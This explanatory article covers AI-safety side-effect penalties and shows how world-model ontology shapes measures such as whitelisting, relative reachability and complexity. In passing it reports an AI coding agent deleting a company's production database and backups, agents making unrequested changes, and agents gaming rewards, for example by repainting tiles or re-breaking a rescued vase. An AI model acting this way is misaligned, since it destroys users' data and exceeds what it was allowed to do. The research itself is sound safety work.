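# How measures for preserving complex structures depend on an AI agent's model of the world

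## What a structure-preservation measure is and why it needs a description of the world

A structure-preservation measure is a rule for scoring how much of some complex structure, such as a coral reef, a library or a population of animals, still exists after an artificial agent has acted. Designers can subtract a penalty from the agent's reward whenever the score falls, which gives the agent a reason to leave the structure alone. The idea is part of AI safety research on side effects, meaning damage that an agent does while pursuing a goal that does not cover the damaged thing. The score must be computed from a description of the world, because nobody can compute it from the world directly, and a capable agent learns its description and may later replace it.

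### Agents, rewards and world models

In machine learning, an agent is a system that repeatedly receives observations and chooses actions. A reward is a number that scores each step, and the agent's training or planning aims to maximize the total. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) gives the standard notation. At time t the world is in a state s_t, the agent takes an action a_t, the world moves with some probability to a new state, and the agent receives an observation o_t that may reveal only part of that state. The reward r(s_t, a_t), however, depends on the state itself. The notation takes the state as given, but a robot in a real house receives pixels from a camera, and someone or something has to work out the state from those pixels before anyone can tell whether the vase is still whole.

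A world model provides this description. Zhu uses the term for any learned representation that captures enough of an environment's structure, state or dynamics to support understanding, prediction or decisions. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) explains that many current designs contain an encoder, which compresses sensor data into a compact "latent state", and a dynamics model, which predicts how the latent state will change. Training, rather than an engineer, typically determines what each number in the latent state stands for. A world model's ontology is the set of kinds of things and properties it uses to describe the world. One model of a forest may contain trees and deer, another may contain flows of carbon and water, and both may predict well. Zhu likewise allows that a world model need not cover everything and that different models may work at different levels of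 abstraction.

A designer apparently can't avoid these problems by building an agent with no world model, if the agent is to be good at a wide range of goals. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that such an agent must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that others can extract this model from the agent's policy, the rule by which it picks actions. It also shows that better performance or more complex goals require a more accurate model, so an agent that keeps improving will eventually have to revise its model.

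### A pond with twelve frogs

A biologist might record 12 frogs in a pond, four each of three kinds, A, B and C. Physically, the pond is an arrangement of molecules, none of which is labelled as part of a frog. A list of those molecules would be a correct description of the pond. So would a list of its cells, a list of its organisms, or an ecologist's account of a single ecosystem with energy and nutrients moving through it.

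A description, written d, is a map from the state of the world to one of these lists. A structure measure, written m, takes the list and returns a number. The simplest measure for the pond is the number of kinds, which is 3 under the biologist's description.

A second measure also takes account of how evenly the frogs divide among the kinds. Let p_i be the share of frogs that belong to kind i. The Shannon entropy of the shares is

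H = −Σ p_i ln p_i

and exp(H) is the effective number of kinds: the number of equally common kinds that would have the same entropy. With four frogs of each kind every share is 1/3, so H = −3 · (1/3) · ln(1/3) = ln 3 ≈ 1.099, and exp(H) = 3.

The two measures give the same value for the undisturbed pond but can give different values once the pond changes. Suppose three of the C frogs die. The counts are now 4, 4 and 1, the shares are 4/9, 4/9 and 1/9, and H falls to about 0.965. The effective number of kinds drops to about 2.62, while the plain number of kinds is still 3. The choice of m therefore determines whether deaths like these count as a loss.

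But neither measure can be computed without d. To count kinds, someone must first decide that frogs are the items to count and which differences between frogs matter. If the input is a list of molecules, "number of kinds" counts kinds of molecule instead.

### The general formula

With d and m in hand, the agent's reward takes this form:

reward = task reward − λ · max(0, m(d(s₀)) − m(d(s)))

Here s₀ is the baseline state, s is the present state, and λ is a positive number that sets how heavily lost structure is penalized. The preservation term, which is everything after the minus sign, is a special case of a scheme that Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) laid out for side effects in general in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. In that scheme, the agent receives its task reward minus a scaled measure of how far the present state deviates from a baseline.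 *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) still summarizes the side-effects literature as a choice of baseline plus a penalty for departing from it.

Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the role of λ, the penalty's weight, with two tasks. An agent crossing a room may break a vase by taking the shortest path, and an agent making an omelette has to break eggs. The penalty should outweigh the second or two that the agent saves by walking through the vase, but not the whole value of the omelette. In the pond example, suppose a construction agent earns 10 for draining the water and m is the number of kinds. Draining takes m from 3 to 0. With λ = 2, the agent nets 10 − 6 = 4 and drains the pond. With λ = 5, it nets 10 − 15 = −5 and does better by leaving the pond alone. The designer can't derive the right λ from the mathematics.

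Because of the max(0, ·), the term penalizes decreases but not increases, which Krakovna and colleagues call a truncated difference. An agent that adds a fourth kind of frog to the pond gains nothing from the preservation term. This is sensible for protecting the existing pond, but odd if the aim is to maximize structure.

A measure that uses the obvious baseline, the state of the world when the agent was switched on, can give the agent a reason to prevent changes it didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues tested this baseline in a small simulated restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi toward a hungry customer. The agent could reach its goal just as fast without touching the dish, but it took the sushi off the belt, because eating is irreversible and the penalty applied whether or not the agent caused the change. An agent looking after a pond would likewise have a reason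 to drive off herons to keep them from eating the fish.

An alternative is to compare the present state with a prediction of what would have happened had the agent done nothing. This removes the interference but can introduce a different fault. In another simulation by Krakovna and colleagues, the agent earned its reward by rescuing a vase from the end of a belt, then put it back on the belt to break, because the do-nothing prediction included a broken vase. A penalty only on lost structure avoids this fault in this case, because an intact vase scores above the baseline and incurs no penalty. Their own remedy is to restart the do-nothing prediction at every step from the state just before the agent's latest action. But any predicted baseline comes from the world model, so the formula now depends on the model twice, once for the description of the present state and once for the baseline.

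Some measures in this family score the agent's options rather than what is present in the world. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes two such measures and builds on them. Relative reachability penalizes an agent for making states harder to reach, and attainable utility preservation penalizes large changes in how well the agent could pursue a set of auxiliary goals.

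### Why anyone wants a preservation term

In April 2026, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the entire production database and backups of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the deletion took nine seconds and required one call to the cloud provider. Firms using the software lost reservations and could not find records for people arriving to collect their cars.

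OpenAI already trains its coding models against milder versions of this. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes training in which a simulated user made conflicting edits while the model was working, and the model received positive reinforcement if it did not revert them. In effect, this rewards preservation, and it needs little extra description of the world because a file either still contains the user's edit or does not. Five months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported results from a test in which models had to finish tasks without overwriting data placed there for the test. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83 for avoiding overwrites, slightly below its predecessor's 0.88, and both scored 0.44 for avoiding overwrites and also completing the task correctly. By September, OpenAI was reporting that GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely to take potentially destructive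 actions, including those causing data loss, in realistic browsing and workplace tests.

The gap between 0.83 and 0.44 is a reminder that an agent can easily preserve things if it gets nothing done. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) trained a small language model to work at a command line, rewarding it for finished tasks and penalizing each destructive command, such as one that wipes a directory. The model took 0.66 harmful actions per episode, compared with 3.71 when trained on task success alone. It also took about three times as many productive actions, so the drop in harm was not due to inactivity. Success rates were statistically equal, but both were very low (about 10 and 12 percent), so the experiment is better evidence about harm than about skill. In a separate test with a penalty and no task reward, success fell to zero in every run. Similarly, without the task reward, the highest possible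 total in the formula above is zero, which an agent can get by never moving if nothing else disturbs the world.

Li and Shi's penalty depends on a list of bad commands that a program can recognize. Nobody can write such a list for a wetland, because the ways to damage it are open-ended and many look like ordinary work. A general measure is appealing because it would detect a loss of structure whatever the cause.

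Some philosophers want such a measure for ethics. In *Universal Ethics* (2019), Vidal and Delahaye propose an ethics for any agent that assigns value, including robots and extraterrestrials. Its first imperative is to preserve organized complexity, and the other two are to augment it and to promote whatever preserves and augments it. They measure organized complexity by logical depth, which is roughly the time that the shortest program for an object takes to produce it. They argue for preserving organized complexity because it took time and effort to appear, cannot reappear quickly once lost, and may turn out to be useful later, as non-Euclidean geometry did for the theory of relativity. They apply the imperative to endangered species, paintings, monuments and data backups. As a rule of thumb, they consider destroying one of a hundred copies of a book less grave than destroying the last copy.

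Vidal and Delahaye count it as an advantage that this notion is purely mathematical and makes no reference to human minds. The advantage is limited, because logical depth applies to strings of 0s and 1s, and somebody must choose how to encode a frog as a string, which means choosing d. Vidal and Delahaye also do not always follow the measure. They concede that applying it strictly would seem to mean valuing a genius above an average person, and they fall back on equal rights because the alternative would create serious social and political difficulties.

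A forum essay, *Instrumental Convergence to Complexity Preservation*, argues that designers might not need to install an imperative to preserve complexity. A more accurate model of the world helps a superintelligence achieve almost any goal. To improve its model, it needs patterns it has not already learned, and it cannot get them from its own simulations, which only work out the consequences of what it already knows. New complexity is scarce because the universe is mostly empty space and gas, and human civilization, together with life on Earth, is the largest known source. Destroying humanity would therefore destroy training data, so a superintelligence whose survival was secure would leave people alone and observe them. The essay is presented as speculative, with a request for criticism.

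A reply in the discussion challenged the argument's weakest point, the assumption that a flourishing society of happy humans is the very best of all the ways to arrange molecules so that they keep generating novelty. A superintelligence might learn more from humans forced to toil at being creative, from an engineered species that was more compliant and just as complex, or from a carefully designed chaotic machine. The response was that interference contaminates the data, much as training a language model on the output of other language models does. This counts somewhat against the forced labor but less against the chaotic machine, which would be a physical process like the weather and need not simulate anything. The objection seems right, and it applies equally to a designer who writes "complexity" into a reward function while thinking of people or frogs. The structure the designer meant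 to protect is one of a great many that could earn the same score.

### Who writes m and who learns d

Usually the designer writes m and the agent learns d. Similarly, in Zhu's framework the designer supplies a reward function and the agent learns a world model from data. For a pond, the designer can easily write "number of kinds", but a model that the designer did not write and may be unable to read sorts light and sound into frogs of kinds A, B and C. This problem is hard to see in the simulated restaurant and conveyor belts of Krakovna and colleagues, because the experimenters built those worlds out of discrete states and knew what every state contained.

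If an agent's model changes while its goal stays fixed, the agent can face what de Blanc (2011) called an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. The agent uses a model, or ontology, to predict and evaluate the results of its actions, and its goal may refer to states or objects in that ontology. If the agent then upgrades or replaces the ontology, the goal may not be well-defined in the new one, and the agent cannot plan toward it until the mismatch is resolved. De Blanc's example is an agent that has learned classical physics and must keep a region of space at a given temperature, which it understands in terms of moving atoms. If it switches to a quantum model, in which atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, it is no longer obvious how it should rate any state. De Blanc proposes a way to translate the goal into the new ontology, rather than fixing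 the ontology forever, which would prevent the crisis but leave the agent not very powerful. The pond-keeping agent would face the same problem if it replaced its list of frogs with a more accurate model stated only in molecules, because it would still have to keep three kinds of frog but its model would no longer contain frogs to sort into kinds.

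## Measures that count or track objects

A preservation term is easiest to write when the world model already includes a list of separate objects. The agent compares the list before and after it acts, and the penalty grows with the differences. Researchers have built several such measures, and some have worked well in small simulated worlds. But someone had to decide in advance what counted as a separate object, and the size of the penalty can depend heavily on that decision.

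### Whitelisting

In *Worrying about the Vase* (2018), the AI safety researcher Alexander Turner, writing under the forum name TurnTrout, proposed a method called whitelisting. The designer permits a few kinds of change and penalizes the agent for any other, rather than listing what the agent must not do.

The agent first splits the scene into objects. It may be unsure what an object is, so it assigns a probability to each possible class. Suppose it gives the thing on the table a 95% chance of being a vase and a 5% chance of being a heap of shards. It swings its arm, looks again, and now gives 5% to "vase" and 95% to "shards". If the change from vase to shards is not on the agent's whitelist of acceptable changes, the agent receives a penalty proportional to the 90 percentage points of probability that moved from one class to the other. The agent learns the whitelist from examples, such as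 videos of such changes.

Each permission on the whitelist applies in one direction, so permission to mend a vase does not include permission to break one. The list is also transitive, so an agent that may turn logs into planks and planks into ash may turn logs into ash. Whitelisting can block some kinds of cheating. Given a can of blue paint and the task of finding the shortest path along blue tiles, an ordinary agent may learn to paint red tiles blue. A whitelisting agent would incur a penalty for each tile it repainted.

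A variant represents each object as a point in a learned latent space instead of assigning it to a class. During training, the agent records where each acceptable change starts and ends in that space. When it later moves an object from one point to another, its penalty is the distance between that change and the closest recorded one. TurnTrout thought it reasonable that nearby points in a well-constructed space would represent similar objects, but wanted further investigation. The designer does not have to name classes, but the penalty depends on distances the network learns in training.

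The experiment used the version with classes. In 100 randomly generated grid worlds, a learning agent earned reward for reaching a goal square quickly, with no explicit penalty for breaking objects along the way. A second agent had the same task plus a whitelist, and both agents classified objects with simulated noise. At reasonable levels of noise, the whitelisting agent completed every level without a side effect, while the first agent broke more than 80 vases. This is good evidence that the penalty steers an agent around objects it can already classify. The experimenter supplied the classes, so the result doesn't show where they would come from.

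Turner listed the assumptions behind the method without claiming that they hold. The agent's model must divide the world into discrete objects. The agent must not need to identify objects on several levels at once, such as a forest, a tree in the forest and the bark of that tree. The ontology must describe the vast majority of bad side effects, at least indirectly. For example, pollution might not be penalized itself but cause many penalized changes later. Finally, the ontology must not shift, as it might if the agent came to regard a tile floor as many separate tiles. In the discussion under *Worrying about the Vase*, Turner said the approach relaxed the problem "by assuming a friendly ontology".

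Some of the method's faults appear even if the ontology never changes. Wiping a hard drive with a powerful magnet incurs no penalty, because the object is still a hard drive afterwards. An agent that discounts small shifts in belief as sensor noise can incur little penalty by doing damage slowly. An agent also needs some way to distinguish an object that has left the camera's view from one that no longer exists. One commenter thought whitelisting would help with housecleaning robots but would stop helping at some point before superintelligence, which seems fair. Turner was also skeptical that it would work in much more capable systems.

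### Relative reachability and "the same state"

Krakovna and colleagues wanted a penalty that did not depend on predefined features of the world. Their measure, relative reachability, asks which states the agent can still get to:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Here s is the present state, s′ is the baseline, and S is the set of all possible states. R(s; x) is the reachability of state x from state s. In the simplest version, it is the highest probability, under any policy, of ever getting from s to x. In the discounted version, a state that takes longer to reach has a lower reachability. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states.

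Krakovna and colleagues designed relative reachability to correct a fault in a simpler measure, which checks only whether the agent can still return to the baseline. The simpler measure gives the maximum penalty after any irreversible act, so it penalizes breaking a hundred vases no more than breaking one. In one of their simulated worlds, an agent had to push a box out of its way. Under the simpler penalty, it pushed the box into a corner, from which nobody could recover it. Under relative reachability, it took a slightly longer route and left the box where it could still be moved.

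Another of the paper's examples is a room with two vases, which has four possible states: both intact, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. The agent can reach all four from the undamaged room. After it breaks the first vase, it can reach only the current state and the state with both broken. It can no longer reach two of the four states, so the penalty is 1/2.

The answer depends on how the designer lists the states. If the description records only how many vases are intact, the room has three states (two, one and none), and breaking a vase puts one of them out of reach. The penalty for the same broken vase is now 1/3. The gap widens quickly with more vases. For a room with 100, the simplest version of the formula gives these penalties, measured from the undamaged room:

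| What the description records | Number of states | Break 1 vase | Break 2 vases | Break all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which vases are intact | 2¹⁰⁰ | 0.50 | 0.75 | almost 1 |
| How many vases are intact | 101 | 0.0099 | 0.0198 | 0.99 |
| Whether any vase is intact | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

All three descriptions are accurate. With the first, an agent has a strong reason to protect the first vase and almost none to protect the twentieth, because each breakage adds half as much to the penalty as the one before. With the second, every vase carries the same small penalty. With the third, the agent can smash 99 vases without penalty. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving each state its own weight, perhaps learned from human feedback, since people value some states more than others. Suitable weights could correct the penalties in any row of this table except the last, where the description doesn't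 distinguish between 100 vases and one. The weights would also be specific to that list of states.

The formula needs a rule for when two states are the same. In the grid worlds, states must be identical, which works because there are few of them and an agent can return to them. TurnTrout pointed out that in the real world, entropy may prevent a return to the exact same configuration of the universe, even for an agent that could compute everything. If states had to match at that level of detail, the measure would register a loss whenever the agent moved, and the loss from breaking a vase would hardly stand out.

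The difficulty arises even in worlds much simpler than the physical one. For *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) built test worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which cells live or die depending on their neighbors. They noted that reachability measures have particular trouble when these worlds contain randomness, because an agent then almost never visits the same state twice.

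In an appendix, Krakovna and colleagues offer a version for large worlds that gives credit for reaching states similar to the target, not just the target itself. The designer chooses how to measure the distance δ between states, since the mathematics works with any choice. Reaching a state at distance δ from the target earns a credit of e^(−δ), so an exact match earns 1 and a state at distance 1 earns about 0.37. For the pond with 12 frogs, δ might compare only the number of frogs of each kind. A pond emptied and restocked with 12 new frogs of the same kinds would then be at distance zero from the original. If δ compared individual frogs, the restocked pond would be a different state, and the agent could never get back to the original. The restocked pond might satisfy a conservation agency, but not somebody who cared about those particular frogs.

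Later variants have the same dependence. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of the field, describes a successor called the future tasks approach, which is equivalent to relative reachability in deterministic worlds. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) objects that the futures this approach and attainable utility preservation protect are the agent's own options. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) raises a similar objection to reachability. An assistant can reduce a bystander's influence over what happens while leaving every state reachable, so a reachability measure registers no change. For example, an agent that locked everyone else out of a library could still reach every book.

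### Penalties over chosen variables

Another way to avoid comparing whole states is to describe the world by a fixed set of variables and penalize changes in them. Wainwright and Eckersley scored side effects this way in SafeLife, using cell types and positions as the variables. For each type, they compared where the cells ended up with where they would have been had the agent done nothing, and computed the least total movement needed to turn one arrangement into the other. Moving a cell a short way counts as a small deviation, while creating a new one counts the same as bringing one from very far away. The measure does not separately track the patterns that a person watching the screen would call objects, such as the "gliders" that crawl across the grid.

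Recent work still has this form. Colaço Carr, Sun and Allen (2025), in *Focused Skill Discovery*, trained agents to practice reusable behaviors, or skills, before receiving any task. Each skill has a target variable, such as the number of resources collected, and the agent pays for what it does to the others:

penalty = √( Σⱼ (wⱼ · Δⱼ)² )

The sum is over the variables the skill is not supposed to affect. Δⱼ is the change in variable j between the start and the end of the skill, and wⱼ is its weight. Colaço Carr and colleagues set each weight to a constant λ divided by the variable's range, so no variable can contribute more than λ.

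The method did well in tests. In one grid world, an agent had to gather resources without trampling three plants, and in another it had to fetch treasure without tracking mud across the floor. The experimenters then trained agents on a faulty reward that left out the plants or the mud. Only the agents with focused skills went on to complete the task as the experimenters intended. With the penalty weight λ set to zero, these agents could not complete the mud task at all, so their success there depended on the penalty.

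The penalty here also depends on the choice of variables. Each plant has its own variable, which is 0 or 1, while all the muddy cells share one variable, a count. In most of the experiments λ was 10, so the penalty for trampling one plant was 10, the same as for muddying the entire floor. The penalty for trampling all three plants was 10√3, or about 17.3. If the plants had shared a count like the mud, the penalty would have been only 3.3 for the first plant and 10 for all three. One plant counted as much as a whole floor because of how the experimenters wrote down the state, and nobody chose that as a judgment of value. Colaço Carr and colleagues acknowledge that predefined variables play a key role in their approach and hope to extend it to other kinds of abstraction.

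The choice of baseline has also changed little. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) has an agent imagine the consequences of an action before taking it, but keeps the step-by-step baseline of Krakovna and colleagues. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) concludes that impact measures are limited to relatively simple environments such as grid worlds, because they require an observable state and advanced agents work in places nobody can fully observe. The objection is sound for wetlands and kitchens but much weaker for software.

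### Side effects in office software

A database is already a list of objects. Its designers have decided what counts as one customer or one calendar event, and a program can check every record. In 2026, this made it practical to measure the side effects of language-model agents doing ordinary office work.

In *Agent-Diff*, Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026) built working replicas of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar and compared the whole database before and after each of 224 tasks. Any change the task did not call for counts as a side effect and fails the run, except changes to a few ignored fields such as timestamps. The comparison identifies each object by its primary key, the unique label a database gives each record. An agent that rewrites every word of a file has therefore modified one object, while an agent that deletes the file and uploads an exact copy under a new key has destroyed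 one object and created another.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) comes even closer to whitelisting. Each of its 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks has a set of permitted changes, and anything the agent writes outside that set counts as collateral damage. In one task, the user asks for a reply to a client's complaint. Four of the eleven models tested sent the reply but also added an unrequested comment to an internal ticket about the same problem. Across all tasks and models, collateral damage occurred in 15.2% of runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal.

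These numbers depend on what counts as a separate object and a separate event. If permission to change a record in one way covers every change to that record, the rate falls to 13.3%. If only changes visible to outsiders count, it falls to 7.6%. The outsider-visible share of the damage is 50% when counted by run and 40% when counted by individual change, because some runs included several changes. The models' ranking stayed fairly similar under all the rules, so the benchmark is more reliable for comparing models than for giving an absolute rate. Three people also judged whether the user had authorized each of 106 changes, and they reached no clear majority on 28.

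Penalties can also change what such agents do. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studied language-model agents that do favors for one another, some of which can damage an absent team's work. With a penalty on harmful favors, the share of these risky favors that did harm fell from 43.9% to 24.1%. The agents also became less helpful, granting 70.5% of favors instead of 77.5%. Li and Shi warn against penalizing lack of progress alone, since the easiest way to avoid unproductive steps is to take none. These methods all work because software already provides records and commands.

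### How many things are there?

In the 1980s the philosopher Hilary Putnam described a tiny world containing three individuals and asked how many objects it contains. The usual count is three, but some logicians hold that any collection of things is itself a thing, called their sum. On their view the world contains seven objects, which are the three individuals, the three pairs and the sum of all three. Putnam argued that the question has no answer until someone chooses how to use the word "object".

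The choice between the two answers affects an agent whose reward contains the number, even though the two parties may well agree on all the facts and merely use a word differently. An ordinary count of the 12 frogs gives 12 objects, and each death lowers it by one. If sums of frogs are included, there are 2¹² − 1 = 4,095 objects. The first death removes 2,048 of them, the second 1,024 and the third 512. Dividing the penalty's weight by 2,048 would restore the original penalty for the first death, but the penalty for the second would then be half as large, so no single weight makes the two counts agree. As with the hundred vases, the penalty halves each time because the measure counts combinations.

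Although nobody would deliberately write a measure that counts every possible collection of frogs, a good description of a pond might reasonably include frogs, breeding pairs, a colony and the community of species the colony belongs to, and some of these are made of others. TurnTrout excludes such descriptions by assuming that objects need not appear on several levels at once, but this assumption is not a reason to prefer one level to another.

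Copies raise a similar question for logical depth (LD), the measure based on computing time that Vidal and Delahaye use. For a world with two components, C₁ and C₂, they distinguish the depth of the whole, LD(C₁ + C₂), from the sum of the parts' depths, LD(C₁) + LD(C₂). If the components are identical books, the sum is twice the depth of one book, but the depth of the whole is about the same as that of one book, because a program that has produced one copy needs very little extra work to print it again.

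Suppose two identical books each have a depth of 100. Their depth is about 100 when measured as a whole and 200 when summed. If an agent burns one, the depth of the whole stays at about 100, so the preservation term is close to zero, but the sum drops by 100. An agent using the depth of the whole could therefore destroy every duplicate in a library with almost no penalty, while an agent using the sum would guard the thousandth copy of a paperback as carefully as a unique manuscript of equal depth. Duplicates also cause trouble in practical testing. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) reports that its automatic checks could not detect duplicate records, although these were rare.

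Vidal and Delahaye do not choose between the totals, and they add three more, which score a world by its least complex component, its most complex component, or the product of all its components' complexities. They say that each total has arguments in its favor. They think any theory of value faces the problem of choosing a total, including one based on happiness, and the problem does arise for theories other than theirs. But every total except the depth of the whole requires dividing the world into components. Vidal and Delahaye assume that the components are well defined, and give humans, countries and galaxies as examples. If the world is described with the shelf as one component, rather than each book, the sum for the two identical books falls from 200 to about 100, even though both books are still on the shelf.

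## Measures of complexity and order

The measures of order and complexity used by physicists, computer scientists and chemists each depend on a choice of description, such as how to group states, which programming language to use, how much detail to blur, or which parts to treat as basic. They apply to any arrangement of matter or any string of symbols, and they don't seem to require a list of objects, as counting vases or frogs does. They look like good candidates for m in a preservation term because a designer could use one formula for both a coral reef and a library.

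### Entropy and the grouping of states

Entropy is the standard measure of disorder in physics, so an agent might protect order by keeping entropy low. The microstate of a gas is the exact position and velocity of every particle. A macrostate is a large class of microstates that share the same values of a few quantities, such as pressure, volume and temperature. Boltzmann's formula for entropy is

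S = k ln W

where W is the number of microstates in the macrostate and k is a constant, which the example below sets to 1. Grouping many detailed states into one less detailed state is a coarse-graining, and W depends on which coarse-graining someone picks.

A box holds four numbered particles, each in the left or right half, which gives 16 microstates. All four start on the left, and then two drift to the right. An observer who records only how many particles are on the left puts the starting state in a class of one, so the entropy S is ln 1 = 0, and the later state in a class of six, so S = ln 6 ≈ 1.79. An observer who records the side of each numbered particle puts each microstate in its own class, so S stays at 0. An observer who records only that the box holds four particles puts all 16 microstates in one class, so S stays at ln 16 ≈ 2.77. If the preservation term penalized rising entropy,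 only the agent that counted the particles on the left, of these three, would be penalized for letting the gas spread.

*Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette, 2014) describes Boltzmann entropy as an objective feature of a microstate that depends on a choice of coarse-graining. It does not measure ignorance, since someone who knows where every particle is can still group states by the number of particles on the left and get an entropy of 1.79. Some physicists dislike this dependence on coarse-graining. *Reminder of Jaynes' views on two key issues of Gibbsian statistical mechanics* (McGlynn, 2025) criticizes a related procedure, which divides the space of possible positions and velocities into small cells and averages within each, as arbitrary because classical mechanics has no natural smallest cell.

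### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it:

K_U(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }

Here x is the string, p is a program, |p| is its length in bits, and U is the computer or programming language that runs it. A string of a million 1s has low complexity because a short loop can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity, because the program has to contain nearly all the tosses. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) stresses that the measure applies to each object on its own, without assuming that it belongs to a larger set. This seems to remove the problem with entropy, whose value depended on the class.

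The complexity of a string still depends on the choice of language U. The invariance theorem limits this dependence: for any two languages, there is a constant c such that no string's complexity differs by more than c between them. This is because an interpreter for the second language can be written in the first. Any program in the second language will then run in the first with the interpreter attached, and the interpreter has the same length whatever the string. The same argument works in the other direction. If c is 1,000 bits, the choice of language hardly matters for a string with a complexity of a million bits, but for a string of 200 bits it can affect the complexity more than the string's contents do.

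The theorem puts no limit on c. Delahaye and Zenil (2008), in *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity*, point out that one can always construct a language that reverses the complexity ranking of two strings. Suppose string A has a complexity of 300 bits and string B has 500. In a new language, the one-bit program "1" prints B, and a 0 followed by any program from the old language does what that program did before. B now has a complexity of 1 bit and A has 301. An agent told to save the more complex string would save B under the old language and A under the new one.

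Nobody would use such a language except to make this point. Kolmogorov expected reasonable languages to differ by hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands, according to *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008). Delahaye and Zenil also found some evidence that simple languages agree. They ran all 4,096 Turing machines of a very small type, and a family of 256 simple cellular automata, which are grids whose cells change according to their neighbors. They counted how often each three-bit string came out, because strings that many programs produce tend to have low complexity. When they grouped each string with its mirror image and its negative, the Turing machines and the automata ranked the groups by frequency in the same order. This is encouraging, but the test covered only three-bit strings, and a description of a pond is much longer.

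A preservation term uses the difference between two complexities, one before the agent acts and one after. Each can shift by up to a constant c when the language changes, so the difference can shift by up to 2c. This bound stays the same however long the strings are, even though a constant matters less to each complexity as strings grow. If two languages disagree by as much as 500 bits, an action that lowers complexity by 800 bits in one language could raise it by 200 in the other. The choice of language can therefore matter most when an action slightly damages a large structure.

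Kolmogorov complexity has other faults as a measure of structure. It is highest for random strings, so an agent that replaced every book in a library with random letters would raise its score. Also, no program can compute it for every string. Bédard's proof starts by supposing that one could. A second program could then use it to search through all strings in order, stop at the first with a complexity above some number B, and print that string. This second program needs only a fixed number of bits plus about 2 log₂ B to write down B, so for large B it is shorter than B bits. But the string it prints has a complexity above B, so no program that short can print it, which is a contradiction. In practice, researchers use the size of a compressed file instead. This gives an upper limit on a string's complexity, but a better compressor might always find a shorter version.

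### Logical depth

Vidal and Delahaye chose logical depth, which the computer scientist Charles Bennett proposed as a way to capture a system's history, to measure organized complexity. A deep string has a short program that takes a long time to run. A random string is not deep, because its shortest program copies it out, which is fast. A string of 1s is not deep either, because a short loop prints it quickly. As *Measuring complexity* (2019) explains, Bennett begins by replacing the system with a string of bits that describes it, so someone has to choose the description d before measuring the system's depth.

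The full definition of a string's depth includes a tolerance, s. The depth is the shortest running time among programs that print the string and are at most s bits longer than the shortest program that does. Suppose the shortest program for some string has 1,000 bits and runs for ten million steps, while another with 1,005 bits finishes in 2,000 steps. With s = 0 the depth is ten million steps, and with s = 10 it is at most 2,000. In a blog post, *what increases when a self organizing system organizes itself* (2012), Bennett argues that using both the time and the tolerance makes depth stable under small changes to the string or the machine. *Randomness, Information, and Complexity* (2012) cautions that such changes can alter the depth drastically unless the tolerance is large.

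Changing the machine can shift Kolmogorov complexity by an additive constant but logical depth by a multiplicative factor, according to *Approximations of Algorithmic and Structural Complexity Validate Cognitive-behavioural Experimental Results* (2015). The factor only limits the change, so one string's depth may double while another's stays the same, and adjusting λ cannot correct for this uneven change.

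Depth could be useful in a preservation term because it is hard to create quickly. Under Bennett's slow growth law, a fast deterministic process cannot turn shallow objects into deep ones, and a fast random process is very unlikely to. An agent that destroyed something deep therefore generally could not quickly make an equally deep replacement from shallow material. But Aaronson and colleagues note that short, fast programs can produce very intricate patterns, including those in Conway's Game of Life. Swirls of milk in coffee need not take long to compute either. Depth could give all of these a low score, and Aaronson and colleagues knew of no efficient way to estimate it.

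### The coffee automaton

Aaronson and colleagues wanted a computable measure that would be low for both plain and random arrangements. They chose a version of apparent complexity, H(f(x)), where f smooths away incidental detail in x and H measures the entropy of what remains. If x is a photograph, f might be a blur.

The test case is a simulated cup of coffee, a square grid in which 1 stands for cream and 0 for coffee. Cream fills the top half at the start. At each step the program swaps two neighboring cells with different contents, either side by side or one above the other, so the cream slowly spreads.

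To measure the cup, the program first replaces each cell with the average of the g × g square centered on it. If g is 3 and five of the nine cells hold cream, the average is 5/9. Next, the program labels each average as mostly coffee, mixed or mostly cream. It then compresses the grid of labels with gzip, an ordinary file compression program, and the size of the resulting file is the estimate of apparent complexity. The compressed size of the original grid is the estimate of entropy.

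The entropy estimate rose as the liquids mixed, while apparent complexity rose and then fell. Two plain layers are easy to describe, and so is a fully mixed cup, because its random details average out to a uniform color. The smoothed picture is hardest to compress when the liquids are partly mixed. Other compression programs gave similar curves, and on larger grids the peak in complexity grew in proportion to the grid's side length.

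The curve depends on g, which Aaronson and colleagues selected by experiment. When g = 1, there is no smoothing, so the measure is the entropy estimate, which rises and does not fall again. When g is large enough that the square around any cell covers the whole grid, every average is 0.5 and apparent complexity stays close to zero throughout. For the same cup, apparent complexity rises and then falls only at intermediate values of g.

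The three buckets also made apparent complexity rise and fall in a second version of the simulation, which a mathematical argument shows never becomes complex. In this version, any number of cream particles could share a cell, and each moved one step in a random direction regardless of the others. The expected amount of cream at a given spot depends only on its row and the time, and if the squares are large enough, the actual amounts stay close to the expected ones. A program therefore needs little more than the grid's width n and the number of steps t to reproduce the smoothed picture, or about log₂ n + log₂ t bits plus a constant. For a grid 100 cells wide after 10,000 steps, that is about 20 bits plus the constant.

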